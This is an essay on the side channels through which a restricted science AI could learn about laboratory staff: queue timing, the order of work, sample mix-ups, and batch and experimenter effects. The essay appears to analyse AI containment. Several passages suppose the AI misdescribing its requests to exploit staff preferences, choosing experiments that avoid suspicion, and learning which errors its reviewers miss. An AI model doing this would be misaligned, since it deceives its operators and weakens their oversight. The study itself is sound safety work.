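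Fixed time slots prevent the leak because the server stays idle when a slot's owner has no jobs to run. Gong and Kiyavash prove that any scheduling rule that makes no random choices and never leaves the server idle while jobs are waiting leaks at least half of a light user's pattern. Such a rule must set who goes first when two jobs arrive together at an empty queue, without any information about which user is the attacker. In the worst case for the attacker, the other user goes first in only half of the slots, and in those slots the attacker learns immediately whether the other user has sent anything.

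Learning "nearly all" of a quiet user's pattern may still reveal very little information. If the user sends a job in one slot out of a hundred, the pattern contains only about 0.08 bits per slot. But a rare job could be the most interesting one, such as an urgent test after an accident.

A laboratory would be much harder to probe than these models, in which the attacker faces a single server, knows its scheduling rule, and can send jobs as often as spare capacity allows. Technicians work in parallel, take breaks, and do jobs of different lengths, and the AI may not know how they choose what to do next. It could probably estimate how busy they are but not reconstruct every other customer's requests. But it wouldn't have to send anything suspicious, because the delays on its ordinary scientific requests would also give it information about the queue.

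### How many bits can pass through a queue

In the imaginary laboratory, a technician decides when to load each sample, the instrument takes an unpredictable time to process it, and the AI sees when the result comes out. Anantharam and Verdú (1996), in *Bits through queues*, calculated how much information a sender can convey to a receiver by choosing when jobs enter a queue, if the receiver sees when they leave.

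They found that the capacity is lowest when processing times follow the exponential distribution, at 1/*e* nats per average processing time. A nat is a unit of information equal to about 1.44 bits, so this is about 0.53 bits. Coleman, Kiyavash and Subramanian, in *An Alternative Proof of the Rate-Distortion Function of Poisson Processes*, give the formula behind this figure. If jobs arrive at rate *λ* and the server can process them at rate *μ*, the capacity is

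*C* = *λ* log(*μ*/*λ*),

which is greatest when the server is busy about 37% of the time. With jobs that take an hour on average, the limit is then 0.53 bits an hour, or about 8.5 bits in a 16-hour day. It falls to 0.26 bits an hour when the instrument is busy 80% of the time and to 0.07 when it is busy 95% of the time. In a long queue, each sample starts when the previous one finishes, so the moment when it joined the queue hardly matters. A busy laboratory therefore reveals its total workload through long waits but gives few clues about individual decisions to load a sample.

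Technicians don't choose their loading times to send messages, so the real leak should be well below these limits. But 0.53 bits isn't a limit for every laboratory, because the exponential distribution gives the *lowest* capacity for a given average processing time. An instrument with more regular processing times would have a higher capacity. The result also means developers can't rely on an instrument's natural irregularity to close the channel.

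Restricting what each result contains doesn't close the timing channel either. In an earlier conference paper, *Bits through queues*, Anantharam and Verdu (1994) considered jobs that each carry one bit. Such a queue can transmit more than one bit per processing time because the timing adds information. For exponential processing times, the formula above gives a total of about 1.06 bits. A laboratory that reduced every result to a yes or a no would therefore still have to consider when it sent the results.

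A technician can usually see when the instrument finishes, and might use this to decide when to load the next job. The 1996 paper shows that such feedback doesn't increase the capacity when processing times are exponential. Aptel and Tchamkerten (2017), in *Bits Through Queues With Feedback*, found that it does for some other distributions, even if the sender learns only each job's start time.

### From the order of work to preferences

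An AI could test which kinds of work the staff favour by sending two requests at once and seeing which one they start first. Suppose that requests of types A and B each take an hour, that the AI varies which one it lists first, and that the staff start A first in 18 of 20 cases. If they had no preference and decided each case separately, the chance of their starting A first at least 18 times would be only about 1 in 5,000.

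Economists and AI researchers often describe such decisions with a logistic choice model,

*P*(A first) = 1/(1 + e^(−*βd*)),

where *d* is how much more the staff value A than B, and *β* is how consistently they act on that difference. If *β* is zero, they choose at random, and if it is very large, they always choose the type they value more. The model implies that the natural logarithm of the odds, or log-odds, equals *βd*. Here the odds are 18 to 2, so *βd* = ln 9, or about 2.2.

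The data determine only the product of how strong the preference is and how consistently staff follow it. Staff with a strong preference who often forget it would produce the same record as staff with a mild preference who follow it carefully. After only 20 cases, the product's 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.7 to 3.7, so staff might choose A anywhere from 68% to 97% of the time.

The AI could separate the two quantities by submitting B earlier than A. Suppose it finds that the staff are equally likely to choose either type when B has already waited four hours. If each hour of waiting counts equally in B's favour, A's advantage equals four hours of waiting, and *β* is 2.2/4 = 0.55 per hour. The AI can now express the preference in hours, but only as the time the staff will keep one kind of request waiting for the sake of the other. This measure doesn't explain why they have that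 preference.

The order in which jobs run is a more reliable guide to priorities than the lengths of the delays. In the earlier example of an instrument whose jobs take an hour on average, the staff might always run urgent jobs before ordinary ones but never interrupt a job that has started. If urgent jobs take up 30% of the instrument's time and ordinary ones 50%, the average waits are 1.1 hours and 5.7 hours. Ordinary jobs wait 1/(1 − *ρ*) times as long as urgent ones, where *ρ* is the fraction of time the instrument is busy. That ratio is 5 here but would be 2 if the instrument were busy half the time. An AI that judged the strength of the staff's preference from the delays would think that they cared more about urgent jobs in busy weeks, even though their rule hadn't changed.

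An AI that sent only ordinary requests might not notice the rule. Its average wait would be 5.7 hours, the same as if the staff treated everyone equally and the instrument was busy 85% of the time.

An AI can also learn about an organization's goals from work that staff have left undone. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) argue in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* that people have usually arranged their surroundings to suit themselves before a robot arrives, so the robot can learn something about their preferences from a single look. In one example, a robot finds an unbroken vase in the middle of a room that somebody has been walking through. The person could have taken a shorter route by breaking the vase, so they must have gone around it deliberately, and the robot should probably avoid it too.

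The method considers everything the person might have done before the robot arrived and calculates, for each possible set of preferences, how likely a person with those preferences would have been to leave the room in its present state. It then looks for the preferences that make this state most likely. In a laboratory, the state could be the list of requests still waiting. If the list contains 30 old requests of type B and none of type A, the staff have probably passed over B many times, and the AI can infer this without having watched them.

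The method requires the robot to start with information about how its surroundings work, roughly how long someone has been acting in them, and what kinds of things that person might care about. It also assumes that the person acts more or less rationally. A restricted science AI might have information about how samples age in a freezer, but its developers would have tried to withhold the rest.

### Why behaviour does not settle what people want

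The assumption of rationality matters a great deal. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) describes behaviour as the product of a reward, which represents what a person wants, and a planner, which represents how the person turns wants into actions. An observer sees only the actions and, because real people make mistakes, has to work out the planner as well as the reward. Many different pairs fit the same behaviour.

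If the staff start A before B, they may want A and pursue it competently. They may also want B but always do the opposite of what would achieve it, or they may want nothing in particular and follow a habit. All three explanations predict the same actions, so observing more actions won't show which one is correct.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation fails too. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and a reward. Since the pair has to reproduce the behaviour, it can't be much simpler than the behaviour itself, and the absurd explanations come close to this minimum. For example, the planner can be "do whatever earns the most reward right now" and the reward "one point for doing what this person does". A realistic account of somebody's goals and typical mistakes contains extra information and is probably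 more complicated. To reach it, the observer needs assumptions about people that don't come from the behaviour, such as that they don't usually act against their own wishes.

People make these assumptions about each other so easily that they rarely notice them. An AI trained on human writing could learn them from that writing, but the problem is more serious for a restricted science AI, which would have no such source.

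It is less clear that this protects the staff. An AI could get quicker results by relying on staff to favour type A requests, whatever their reason for doing so. It could describe a type B request as type A, or send B requests only when no type A work is waiting. Armstrong and Mindermann's competing explanations predict the same behaviour in every situation, so an AI that could predict everything the staff would do could exploit their behaviour without choosing between the explanations. The explanations matter more when the AI has seen only ordinary days and is trying to predict how people would respond to something new, such as an offer or a threat, because habit and desire could lead to very different responses.

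### What the timing of medical tests reveals

Hospitals provide much better evidence that the timing of requests can reflect human judgement. The result of a blood test depends on the patient's body, while its timing depends largely on somebody's decision to order it. In *Biases in electronic health record data*, Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018) compared how well the results and timing of 272 types of laboratory test predicted whether patients would be alive three years later. They used the records of all 669,452 patients treated at two Boston hospitals in one year.

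For example, both high and low white blood cell counts can be signs of illness. But patients with normal counts whose doctors ordered the test at 4 a.m. had a lower three-year survival rate (85.4%) than patients tested at 4 p.m. whose counts were too low (93.0%) or too high (91.4%). Agniel and colleagues explain that doctors generally see only sick patients in the middle of the night.

The time since the previous test was even more informative. Among patients with a normal count less than a day after an earlier one, 78.9% survived. More than 95% of patients who had gone at least a year between tests survived, even when their count was abnormal. A doctor who repeats a test within a day is probably worried about the patient, whatever the result.

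The researchers built simple statistical models to compare timing and results across all the tests. Every model included the patient's age, sex and race. One version added the test result and whether it was abnormally high or low, and another added the hour and day of the order. For 210 types of test, they could also include an earlier test of the same type and the time between the two. Timing or results improved the predictions for 174 of those 210, and timing was the better predictor for 118 of the 174 (68%).

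Much of timing's advantage seems to come from knowing how long it has been since the patient's previous test. When the models used only one test per patient, the result was the best single predictor for 106 types of test, and the hour of the order was the best for 104. With two tests, the time between them was the best for 76 types, the latest result for 56, and the hour for 47. An AI that could recognise repeated work would therefore have an advantage over one that saw each result separately.

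Whether a doctor ordered a test was also significantly associated with survival for 233 of the 272 tests. Most of these tests were associated with lower survival, but 22 were associated with higher survival, including cholesterol and prostate tests that doctors often order at routine check-ups. The effect can be tiny for any one patient. The overall survival rate was 95.0%, compared with 92.9% for the third of patients who had a white cell count, so knowing whether a patient had one provides only about 0.003 bits of information, on average, about whether that patient will survive.

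Agniel and colleagues kept their models simple because they wanted to compare the two kinds of data rather than make the best possible predictions. They also warn that it can be hard to tell what a timing pattern represents. Inpatients have more early-morning tests than outpatients, which explains only part of the effect of the hour. Some substances in the blood also rise and fall naturally during the day. The same pattern of orders can have different causes in different parts of a hospital.

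Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, tested how much such evidence could reveal without any test results. They trained models on administrative records of 42.9 million hospital admissions, using only data generated by clinicians' actions. The most detailed version included the hospital's first-day charges, which show what the staff did but not what they found.

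Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues scored the models by AUC, which is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who had the outcome than to one who didn't. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The models scored 0.89 for death in hospital, 0.82 for an unusually long stay, and 0.71 for readmission within 30 days. These figures are close to published scores for models that used full medical records. They take this as a warning that a medical AI may seem to understand patients when it has mostly learned to predict what clinicians will do next.

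Models trained on MIMIC-IV, a public database of hospital records, allow a more direct comparison. Models given only the pattern of test orders predicted deaths in hospital with an AUC of 0.905 across 45,805 admissions not used in training, while those given laboratory results and vital signs reached 0.932. Combining the two raised the AUC only to 0.934, so they contained much of the same information. Test orders also predicted deaths about equally well for patients admitted by day (0.901) and by night (0.916), which suggests that the predictions don't depend mainly on when people work.

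Researchers in these studies used doctors' behaviour to learn about patients, whereas the developers of a restricted science AI worry about what it would learn about the staff. But the orders predict survival largely because they reflect what doctors noticed and believed, so they also carry information about the doctors. The closest equivalent in the imaginary laboratory is a technician's decision to repeat, hurry or double-check a run. If a second reading that the AI didn't request arrives soon after the first, somebody probably doubted the first one, even if the two agree.

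An AI whose only goal is good science would have a reason to study technicians' decisions to repeat or delay a measurement. The technician may have noticed a cloudy tube or a strange smell that no data field records. If repeats or delays help predict which readings are wrong, training that rewards accurate predictions will also reward the AI for learning how technicians react. The AI could therefore develop a partial model of human judgement even if its developers never asked for one.

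### Other reasons for doing one request first

Doctors' decisions are relatively easy to interpret because researchers know what doctors are trying to do. An AI that saw A start before B in 18 of 20 cases would have to consider many explanations that involve no preference for A.

The time each job takes can explain why staff run one before another. If A takes one hour and B takes three, doing A first completes the jobs after one hour and four hours, an average of 2.5. Doing B first completes them after three hours and four, an average of 3.5. Staff who care equally about both would therefore do A first. Under the usual rule for reducing the total harm from waiting, they would start with B only if an hour's delay to B mattered more than three times as much as an hour's delay to A. If the AI saw A run first, it could conclude that delaying B doesn't matter more than three times as much, but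 not that A is more important.

The setup of an instrument can have the same effect. Suppose A needs a heating block at 37°C, B needs it at 60°C, and changing the temperature takes an hour. Staff may first run whichever type matches the current setting. If other customers' work keeps the block at 37°C 90% of the time, the AI should expect A to go first in about 18 of every 20 cases. It could discover the cause by checking whether B goes first after another B, if it knew how the instrument had been used.

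Supplies are harder to check. Once somebody opens a bottle of reagent that spoils within two days, it makes sense to run every job that needs it before it does. A shortage can last much longer and look like a prohibition. An AI that knew nothing about suppliers might have concluded that somebody objected to the enzymes the GPT-5 project couldn't buy.

Deadlines produce temporary preferences. If the laboratory has promised to send a customer type A results by the end of the month, staff may put type A jobs first for three weeks and then go back to the order of arrival. An AI that watched for long enough would notice the change, but it would see the same thing if the managers had lost interest in type A. A preference that returned at regular intervals would be better evidence of deadlines.

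Even when the order of jobs reflects a real preference, it may not be the preference of the people doing the work. A technician may be following a manager's instruction, the manager may be honouring a contract, or scheduling software may be applying a rule written years ago and not reviewed since. The order would be the same in each case, but an AI would have to persuade a different person to change it.

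The 20 cases may also represent far fewer than 20 decisions. The choice model treats each case as separate evidence, but a manager might write "A first" on a whiteboard and leave it there for two weeks, while the technicians follow it in 18 cases and overlook it in two. The AI would then have 20 observations of whether technicians follow instructions, but only one of what the manager wanted.

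## Errors and sample mix-ups

Technicians sometimes pick up the wrong tube. The AI can often detect the mix-up without being told, because many samples contain evidence of their identity. The pattern of mistakes can also show how someone handled the samples.

### How data contradict a label

The simplest check, like the one that exposed errors in ENCODE's donor records, uses sex. A sample labelled "male" probably has the wrong label if the female-specific gene *XIST* is active and the Y chromosome's genes are not. The check can't detect a swap between two women or two men. *Erroneous sample annotation* (Grinberg, 2015) estimates that the check reveals about half of all mix-ups when a dataset has similar numbers of each sex.

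A better check compares two kinds of data from the same individual. Some genetic variants strongly affect how active a gene is, so gene activity in a mouse's liver can predict which variants are in the mouse's DNA. If the liver sample labelled "mouse 12" fits the DNA labelled "mouse 13" at nearly every such gene, but doesn't fit the DNA labelled "mouse 12", somebody has probably mislabelled one of the samples. Westra and colleagues built a program called MixupMapper on this idea in 2011.

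Broman, Keller and colleagues (2015), in *Identification and Correction of Sample Mix-Ups in Expression Genetic Data*, used a similar method on more than 500 mice. To predict which variant of a gene a mouse carried, they took the 40 mice with the most similar activity for that gene and accepted a variant if more than 80% of them shared it. They then compared these predictions with every DNA sample. A correctly labelled sample best matches the mouse named on its label, so a poor match to that mouse and a good match to another indicates a mix-up. The method works even though some of the labels it learns from are wrong, because the correct labels usually outnumber them.

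An error can also show up as two samples that match too closely. Broman and colleagues found six pairs of supposedly different mice whose DNA readings were over 98% identical, which suggests that the same DNA was in both wells. The small differences are evidence against a copied data file, which would have given identical readings.

None of these checks requires any knowledge of laboratories or people. Current AI models can do some of this work, though not reliably. *DISCERN* (Huang, Tapia-Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on real biological datasets, most of which contained planted defects, such as a sample whose gene activity contradicted its recorded sex. The models earned perfect scores in 60.8% of these data-checking tests. But when the data had no defects, they correctly accepted them in only 19 of 64 cases. An AI that raises so many false alarms could easily conclude,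 wrongly, that a technician had been careless.

### How common mix-ups are

Toker, Feng and colleagues (2016), in *Whose sample is it anyway?*, applied the sex check to 70 public datasets of human gene activity. The sex indicated by gene activity didn't match the label in 83 of 4,160 samples (2%), and these samples were spread across 32 of the datasets (46%). *Large-scale labeling and assessment of sex bias in publicly available expression data* later covered many more kinds of data and found nearly the same rates for humans, with mismatches in 2% of samples and 52% of studies.

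A wrong label can mean that somebody swapped two tubes or recorded a donor's sex incorrectly. Toker and colleagues could tell which was more likely in four other datasets, because four laboratories had studied brain tissue from the same group of people. An incorrect record would have caused the same contradiction in every laboratory that used that person's tissue. Instead, one dataset had one contradictory sample, another had five from different people, and the other two had none. The records were probably right and the samples mixed up, either in those two laboratories or on the way there.

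Estimates of the mix-up rate from methods that don't depend on sex vary widely. According to Broman and colleagues, the MixupMapper study found mix-ups in 3% of samples across several public datasets and in 23% of samples in the worst one. *reGenotyper*, by Zych, Snoek and colleagues, reports an average of 4% across eight published datasets. It adds that MixupMapper can't find accidental duplicates or samples from outside the study, so its figures may be too low.

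Two cases are much worse than this average. Broman and colleagues found that at least 18% of their DNA samples were involved in mix-ups, and *DRAMS* reports 201 mix-ups, or 12.5% of the data, in a project on the human brain. Such cases may attract attention because they are so bad. *Identification of Sample Processing Errors in Microbiome Studies Using Host Genetic Profiles* (Urban, Brown Kav and colleagues, 2025) reports errors in only 4 of 247 samples (1.6%), all in one of the four batches. *A catalog of transcriptome genetic regulation in a consanguineous Middle Eastern biobank* reports swaps for just four participants in a project that kept 1,882 samples, although another 43 participants probably had contaminated samples.

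Hospitals are usually more careful than research laboratories. *Idéfix* gives a typical sample mix-up rate of 3% for genomics research and 0.01% to 0.1% for diagnostic laboratories. But *Rapid brain tumor classification from sparse epigenomic data* cites a survey of 122 laboratories in which 1.12% of blood-bank specimens had labelling errors, so the error rate also depends on the type of specimen.

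### Reconstructing a shifted plate

Broman and colleagues first suspected a problem when the X-chromosome data for 36 mice contradicted their sex. Four of these were probably minor misreadings. After matching all the samples, they found that 84 of the 554 DNA samples belonged to a different, identifiable mouse, 12 were wrong but impossible to trace, and five were duplicates. The sex check had missed most of these errors because the samples had usually moved by only one or two positions, and neighbouring samples were often from mice of the same sex.

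The DNA was in plates of 96 small wells, with eight rows labelled A to H and 12 numbered columns. This is what the analysis revealed about four consecutive wells in column 7 of plate 1632:

| Well | Intended sample | Sample found |
|---|---|---|
| E07 | First | First |
| F07 | Second | First again |
| G07 | Third | Untraceable, presumably the second |
| H07 | Fourth | Third |

The samples that followed were mostly one well late as well, and the shift continued into column 9.

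In this part of plate 1632, the samples are one well late, apparently because a technician put the first sample into two wells and then carried on with the second. Simply Statistics' *Sample mix-ups in datasets from large studies* (2012), which describes a talk in which Broman showed a shift of over 50 samples, suggests that the person pipetting skipped a sample. That explanation fits less well, because skipping a sample would put every later one a well early.

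The shift runs down one column and on into the next, so the technician probably filled the plate in that order. Broman and colleagues attribute the shifts to a single-channel pipette, which fills one well at a time. An eight-channel pipette fills a whole column at once, so a mistake with it would be more likely to displace a whole column.

A long shift is unlikely to be a coincidence. If misplaced samples landed at random in the plate's other 95 wells, each would have a 1 in 95 chance of being exactly one well late, and the chance of ten in a row would be about 1 in 60 billion billion.

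Urban and colleagues found that the DNA in wells C3 to F3 matched the donors of the samples immediately to the right, in C4 to F4. They concluded that somebody had pipetted those four samples twice. They confirmed three of the matches using DNA from the donors' blood. The fourth donor had no blood data, but the misplaced sample matched two others from that donor.

Urban and colleagues needed a map of the plate to explain the error, but an AI that chooses its own experiments might not. Suppose it requests eight reactions whose yields should rise from 10% to 80% in steps of 10, and it receives 10, 20, 30, 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70. The third mixture probably went into two wells. The AI could detect most mix-ups in a well-understood reaction by choosing samples that each have a distinctive expected result. This is also good experimental practice, so it would be unlikely to raise suspicion.

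### What different errors look like

Swaps between samples with consecutive numbers suggest that somebody picked up the tube next to the right one. In the mouse study, the fat samples from mice 3583 and 3584 were swapped, as were the pancreas samples from mice 3598 and 3599. If the tubes were racked in numerical order, these mistakes would be easy to make by hand. But the kidney samples from mice 3510 and 3523 were also swapped, so not every swap involved consecutive numbers.

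Sometimes one well contains two samples. *Identification of sample mix-ups and mixtures in microbiome data* found strong evidence of this in 15 of 297 samples from mice. The unwanted sample made up between 16% and 95% of the mixture, and more than half of it in ten cases. Urban and colleagues list two possible causes of mixtures. A technician may mistakenly pipette into the same well twice, or liquid may leak between wells without any human error.

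People who read a scale by eye often round to a favourite digit, usually 0 or 5, a habit statisticians call digit preference. If all ten final digits are equally likely, 20% of readings should end in 0 or 5. If a technician rounds 30% of readings to the nearest 5 and reads the others exactly, that share rises to 0.3 + (0.7 × 0.2) = 44%, and 25 readings are enough to make the excess three times its standard error.

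If an instrument displays only multiples of 5, all its readings end in 0 or 5, so a partial excess of those digits is better evidence that a person recorded the readings. Software can also leave patterns in the digits. If a program converts whole degrees Fahrenheit to Celsius and rounds to one decimal place, the final digit is never 5. Digit preference disappears when an instrument sends its readings directly to a computer.

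If someone typing a number swaps two neighbouring digits *a* and *b*, the error is a multiple of 9, because (10*a* + *b*) − (10*b* + *a*) = 9(*a* − *b*). Typing 673 instead of 637, for example, gives an error of 36. About one in nine arbitrary errors would also be a multiple of 9, so a single case proves little, but ten such errors out of ten would be convincing. A misplaced decimal point makes a value ten times too large or too small. To recognise either mistake, the AI needs a good estimate of the correct value, perhaps from repeated measurements.

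Instrument faults tend to recur on the same machine, whoever loads the samples. A blocked channel affects the same position on every plate until somebody repairs it, and a failing lamp makes readings drift. A robot programmed with the wrong starting position can shift a whole plate, but the shift usually starts at the first well and recurs on the next plate. A shift that starts in the middle of one plate and never recurs looks more like a lapse of attention. Somebody who sorts one spreadsheet column without the others can also scramble the labels, but this wouldn't put the same DNA in two wells.

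The stage at which an error happens is another clue to its cause. *The Nature, Causes, and Clinical Impact of Errors* classified 327 errors from voluntary incident reports about medical tests. Of the 252 that arose before the analysis, 65% had human causes and 5% technical ones. Of the 44 that arose during it, 23% had human causes and 61% technical ones. Staff may have reported some kinds of error more readily than others, but the contrast is large. A restricted science AI that saw accurate measurements attached to the wrong samples would have reason to look for the cause outside the instrument.

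### Tiredness, workload and experience

If errors became more common at certain hours, the AI might learn when staff were tired or rushed. Laboratory evidence on which shift has more errors is mixed. *Performance Analysis of Clinical Chemistry Laboratory Using Sigma Metrics* found 41 mislabelled specimens in the morning shift and 115 in the afternoon at an Ethiopian hospital. In *Pre-analytical errors in a high-volume Bangladeshi diagnostic centre*, 65.1% of errors came from morning shifts.

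These figures don't show which shift was more careful, because one may have handled more samples. *Evaluation of Pre-Analytical Performance Using IFCC Quality Indicators* reports the same problem. Its laboratory rejected the most specimens in the morning, but the researchers couldn't verify how many tests each shift had done, so they compared only the types of fault. These were similar across shifts, with damaged blood cells, the most common fault, accounting for 74.6% of rejections in the morning, 78.6% in the evening and 76.8% at night. An AI could calculate each shift's error rate, which these researchers couldn't, because it could count the requests it sent.

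Radiologists' reports provide better figures, although reading a scan is different from handling a tube. *Challenges of after-hours pediatric imaging* reviews a study in which the rate of major discrepancies in X-ray, ultrasound and CT reports rose only from 0.13% by day to 0.14% overnight. The rise was larger for MRI scans and CT scans of blood vessels, from 0.15% to 0.23%. The review also covers a study in which errors peaked 10 to 12 hours into a shift. *Reporting Discrepancy Resolved by Findings and Time* found more major discrepancies in ankle X-ray reports after midnight, but the increase was not quite statistically significant.

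*Reflections on training and management of junior radiologists* found no significant difference in correction rates between day and night, though the rate was slightly lower at night. It attributes this to a lighter workload at night, about 20 reports an hour instead of 26, and to rest periods enforced by the hospital. A lighter workload can therefore offset the effect of tiredness.

High workloads do seem to reduce accuracy in some jobs. The ASC Cytology Taskforce (2012) reviewed studies of staff who check slides of cells for signs of cancer. Workload made no difference to accuracy below 60 slides a day, but above about 100 the staff could miss more serious abnormalities. In *Hidden and Understaffed*, a Canadian laboratory technologist gave her impression, without a count, that she or her colleagues might have made transcription errors under the stress of the pandemic.

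*Causes behind error rates for predictive biomarker testing* notes that laboratories that test more samples a year tend to score better in external quality checks, but it found that they also made more personnel errors. In *Partitioning All-Cause Pre-Analytical Laboratory Rejections*, urgent samples failed quality checks less often than routine ones (1.25% versus 2.51%). The study suggests that urgent samples spend less time waiting and that more experienced staff may collect them, but it had no data on who did.

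An AI that detected more errors in one period could not conclude that the staff were tired, because they might have been busy, new to the job, or working with more difficult samples.

### How much errors reveal

Errors are too rare to carry much information per result. If 2% of results are wrong, knowing whether a result is wrong provides at most 0.14 bits on average, and very little of that is about the staff. Suppose the imaginary laboratory's day shift makes errors in 1% of results and its evening shift in 3%. Whether a result is wrong reveals only about 0.004 bits about which shift produced it, while a completion time reveals the full bit needed to identify the shift.

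The AI would need about 880 results from each shift before the difference between error rates of 1% and 3% was three times its standard error. At 20 results per shift each working day, that would take about nine weeks. Distinguishing 0.13% from 0.14% by the same standard would take more than 400 years.

The pattern of an error can be much more informative than its frequency. If a sample is dispensed twice and the row of samples after it is shifted by one well, the error is hard to explain without something that works through a list in order and occasionally loses its place. Other evidence is easier to explain without a human operator. Finishing times that stop at night could come from a timer, and steady differences in technique between technicians could look like differences between machines. A restricted science AI might still attribute the dispensing error to an unreliable robot, but it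 would have learned the order of the work and the kind of mistake to expect, and it could use both without deciding what had made the mistake.

Developers can't sensibly tell the AI to ignore mix-ups, because finding them improves the science. After Broman and colleagues corrected the mix-ups in their data, they had strong evidence linking nine chromosomes to insulin levels, up from four.

The most sensitive information may be in the errors that the staff fail to notice. Toker and colleagues checked the publications behind the mislabeled datasets, and 12 of them had enough detail to confirm that the same wrong labels had been published. In the imaginary laboratory, an error rate of 2% would give the AI about 200 errors a year, each with a quality flag. If shifted rows usually came back as "suspect" and swaps between similar samples came back as "sound", the AI would learn which mistakes its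 reviewers missed. It could then predict their oversights from a table of errors and flags, without the psychological model that worried Kumar and Garrabrant.

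## How the person doing an experiment alters the measurement

Technicians affect results even when they make no mistakes. Two people can follow the same written protocol and get slightly different numbers, because no protocol specifies every detail of how they carry it out. An AI that learned to recognise these differences could sort its results by person without relying on names, completion times or mislabelled tubes.

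### From a technician's hands to a number

Suppose a technician in the imaginary laboratory starts 96 identical enzyme reactions by adding enzyme to one well after another, then heats the whole plate to stop them an hour after filling the last well. At five seconds per well, the first reaction runs for nearly eight minutes longer than the last. If the product builds up steadily, the first well ends up with 13% more of it. A colleague who takes three seconds per well would produce a difference of 8%. The AI could use this slope across the plate to work out the order in which the technician filled the wells and how fast they worked. The slope disappears if the technician also stops the reactions one by one, in the same order and at the same speed.

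If a technician's way of handling a pipette delivers 2% more enzyme, the reaction usually runs about 2% faster. If the technician prepares a calibration standard with the same habit, the results for every sample the laboratory compares with that standard shift together.

With tissue, much of the variation arises before anyone takes a measurement. Pathologists usually examine thin slices of tumour stained with two dyes, hematoxylin and eosin. *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy* (Howard, Dolezal and colleagues, 2021) describes how the preparation alters the picture. Staff either freeze the tissue or preserve it in formalin and embed it in paraffin, and each method leaves its own flaws. The colours depend on the dye recipe and on how long the slide stays in each dye. The scanner's calibration and resolution then affect the digital image.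 A technician may control the time in the dye, but the hospital probably chose the recipe and the scanner.

Some measurements also depend on a person's judgement. If two people take turns counting how often a mouse slips on a narrow beam, they may disagree about what a slip is, and the AI's data would show only that the mouse seemed clumsier on some days.

### Why batches are easy to recognise

A batch effect is more than a constant added to every reading. For a sample *s* from batch *k*, a simple model of the measured activity of gene *g* is

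*y*(*s*,*g*) = *x*(*s*,*g*) + *b*(*k*,*g*) + noise,

where *x* is the true activity and *b* is the shift that the batch causes. The shift depends on the gene as well as the batch, so the same batch can raise one gene's reading and lower another's. Biologists routinely normalize such data, which means adjusting each sample so that its overall range of values matches the others. Normalization removes a shift that all the genes share, but it can leave the gene-specific shifts in place. Samples from the same day may therefore still cluster together afterwards.

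These shifts can be small and still identify the batch, because one sample provides thousands of readings. Suppose two batches differ by a fifth of a standard deviation in every gene, up in some and down in others, and the AI has learned the pattern from earlier samples. With one gene, it would assign a new sample to the right batch 54% of the time. With 100 genes it would be right 84% of the time, and with 1,000 genes 99.9%. These figures assume the noise in each gene is independent. Real genes vary together, so the AI would need more of them to reach the same accuracy.

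In the earlier example of two technicians with slightly different turnaround times, the AI needed 200 results from the same person to reach 99%. Here a single sample could be enough, and the AI wouldn't have to link it to any other new result. An experiment that returns one yield is much safer in this respect than one that returns the activity of every gene in a cell.

Researchers usually define batches by date, so a difference between batches can come from anything that changed between those days, such as the room temperature, the ozone in the air, the age of a reagent or the person on duty. An AI that can tell Monday's samples from Tuesday's hasn't yet learned whether the person or something else caused the difference.

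### Measuring the experimenter's share

Pain research offers some of the clearest evidence that the experimenter affects the measurement. *Use of Inbred Strains for the Study of Individual Differences* (Chesler, 2002) analysed results from 8,034 mice that 11 people had tested over eight years. In the test, a mouse enters a small pocket of cloth and cardboard, the experimenter dips its tail in water at 49°C, and a stopwatch measures how long the mouse takes to pull its tail out. A longer time means the mouse is less sensitive to pain.

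Chesler first used a program that repeatedly splits the data into groups with more similar times, and ranked each factor by how much it helped make those splits. The experimenter ranked highest, ahead of the mouse's genotype. But some experimenters had tested only some strains, so the ranking could have attributed an effect of strain to the experimenter, or the reverse. The mouse ENCODE data had a similar problem, because species and batch coincided.

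She therefore ran a balanced experiment on a single day. Two experimenters each tested 96 mice, with equal numbers of every combination of strain, sex, time of day and position in the order of testing. This design allows a variance decomposition, which divides the total variation among its sources. The calculation has three steps:

1. Add up the squared distance of every measurement from the overall average. The total was 262.
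2. Replace each measurement with its experimenter's average and add up the squared distances again. The two averages each lay about 0.68 seconds from the overall one, which gives 192 × 0.68², or about 89.
3. Divide the second sum by the first. The experimenter's share is 89/262, or 34%.

The same steps give the share for each of the other factors.

| Factor | Importance in the archive (highest = 100) | Share of variance in the balanced experiment |
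|---|---|---|
| Experimenter | 100 | 34% |
| Genotype | 78 | 27% |
| Season | 36 | Not varied |
| Mice per cage | 20 | Not varied |
| Time of day | 17 | 3% |
| Sex of the mouse | 15 | 0.4% |
| Humidity | 12 | Not varied |
| Order of testing | 9 | 3% |

Most of the remaining variance came from combinations of factors and from unexplained differences between mice. *Identification and ranking of genetic and laboratory environment factors* (Chesler, Wilson and colleagues, 2002), the journal article on this work, attributes 42% of the variance to the environment, which includes the experimenter, and 18% to interactions between genes and environment. The corresponding figures in the thesis are 45% and 15%.

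The 34% is specific to these two experimenters and three strains of mice. The share would have been smaller if the experimenters had had more similar habits, and a wider range of strains could have made genotype look more important. The figure also includes the effect of everything that differed between the two people that day, including their clothes.

Nobody in this work tried to identify the experimenter from a mouse's response, but the figures allow a rough estimate of how often that would succeed. The two experimenters' averages were about 1.4 seconds apart, and the typical spread within each experimenter's results was about 0.95 seconds. If the results followed bell curves of equal width, an observer could name the right experimenter from one mouse about 76% of the time. An observer who also allowed for strain, sex, time of day and order of testing might reach 87%. One experimenter's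 results were actually about twice as widely spread as the other's, which would give the observer another clue.

The difference between the experimenters' measurements also depended on the mouse strain, and this interaction accounted for another 5% of the variance. An AI that chose its own mice could therefore order the strain whose measurements differed most between the two people, and the request would not seem strange.

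### What the mice were responding to

All the experimenters in the archive had learned the test from the head of the laboratory or from a graduate student he had trained. They could not collect data until their results were consistent and within the usual range. Large differences between experimenters evidently remained despite this shared training.

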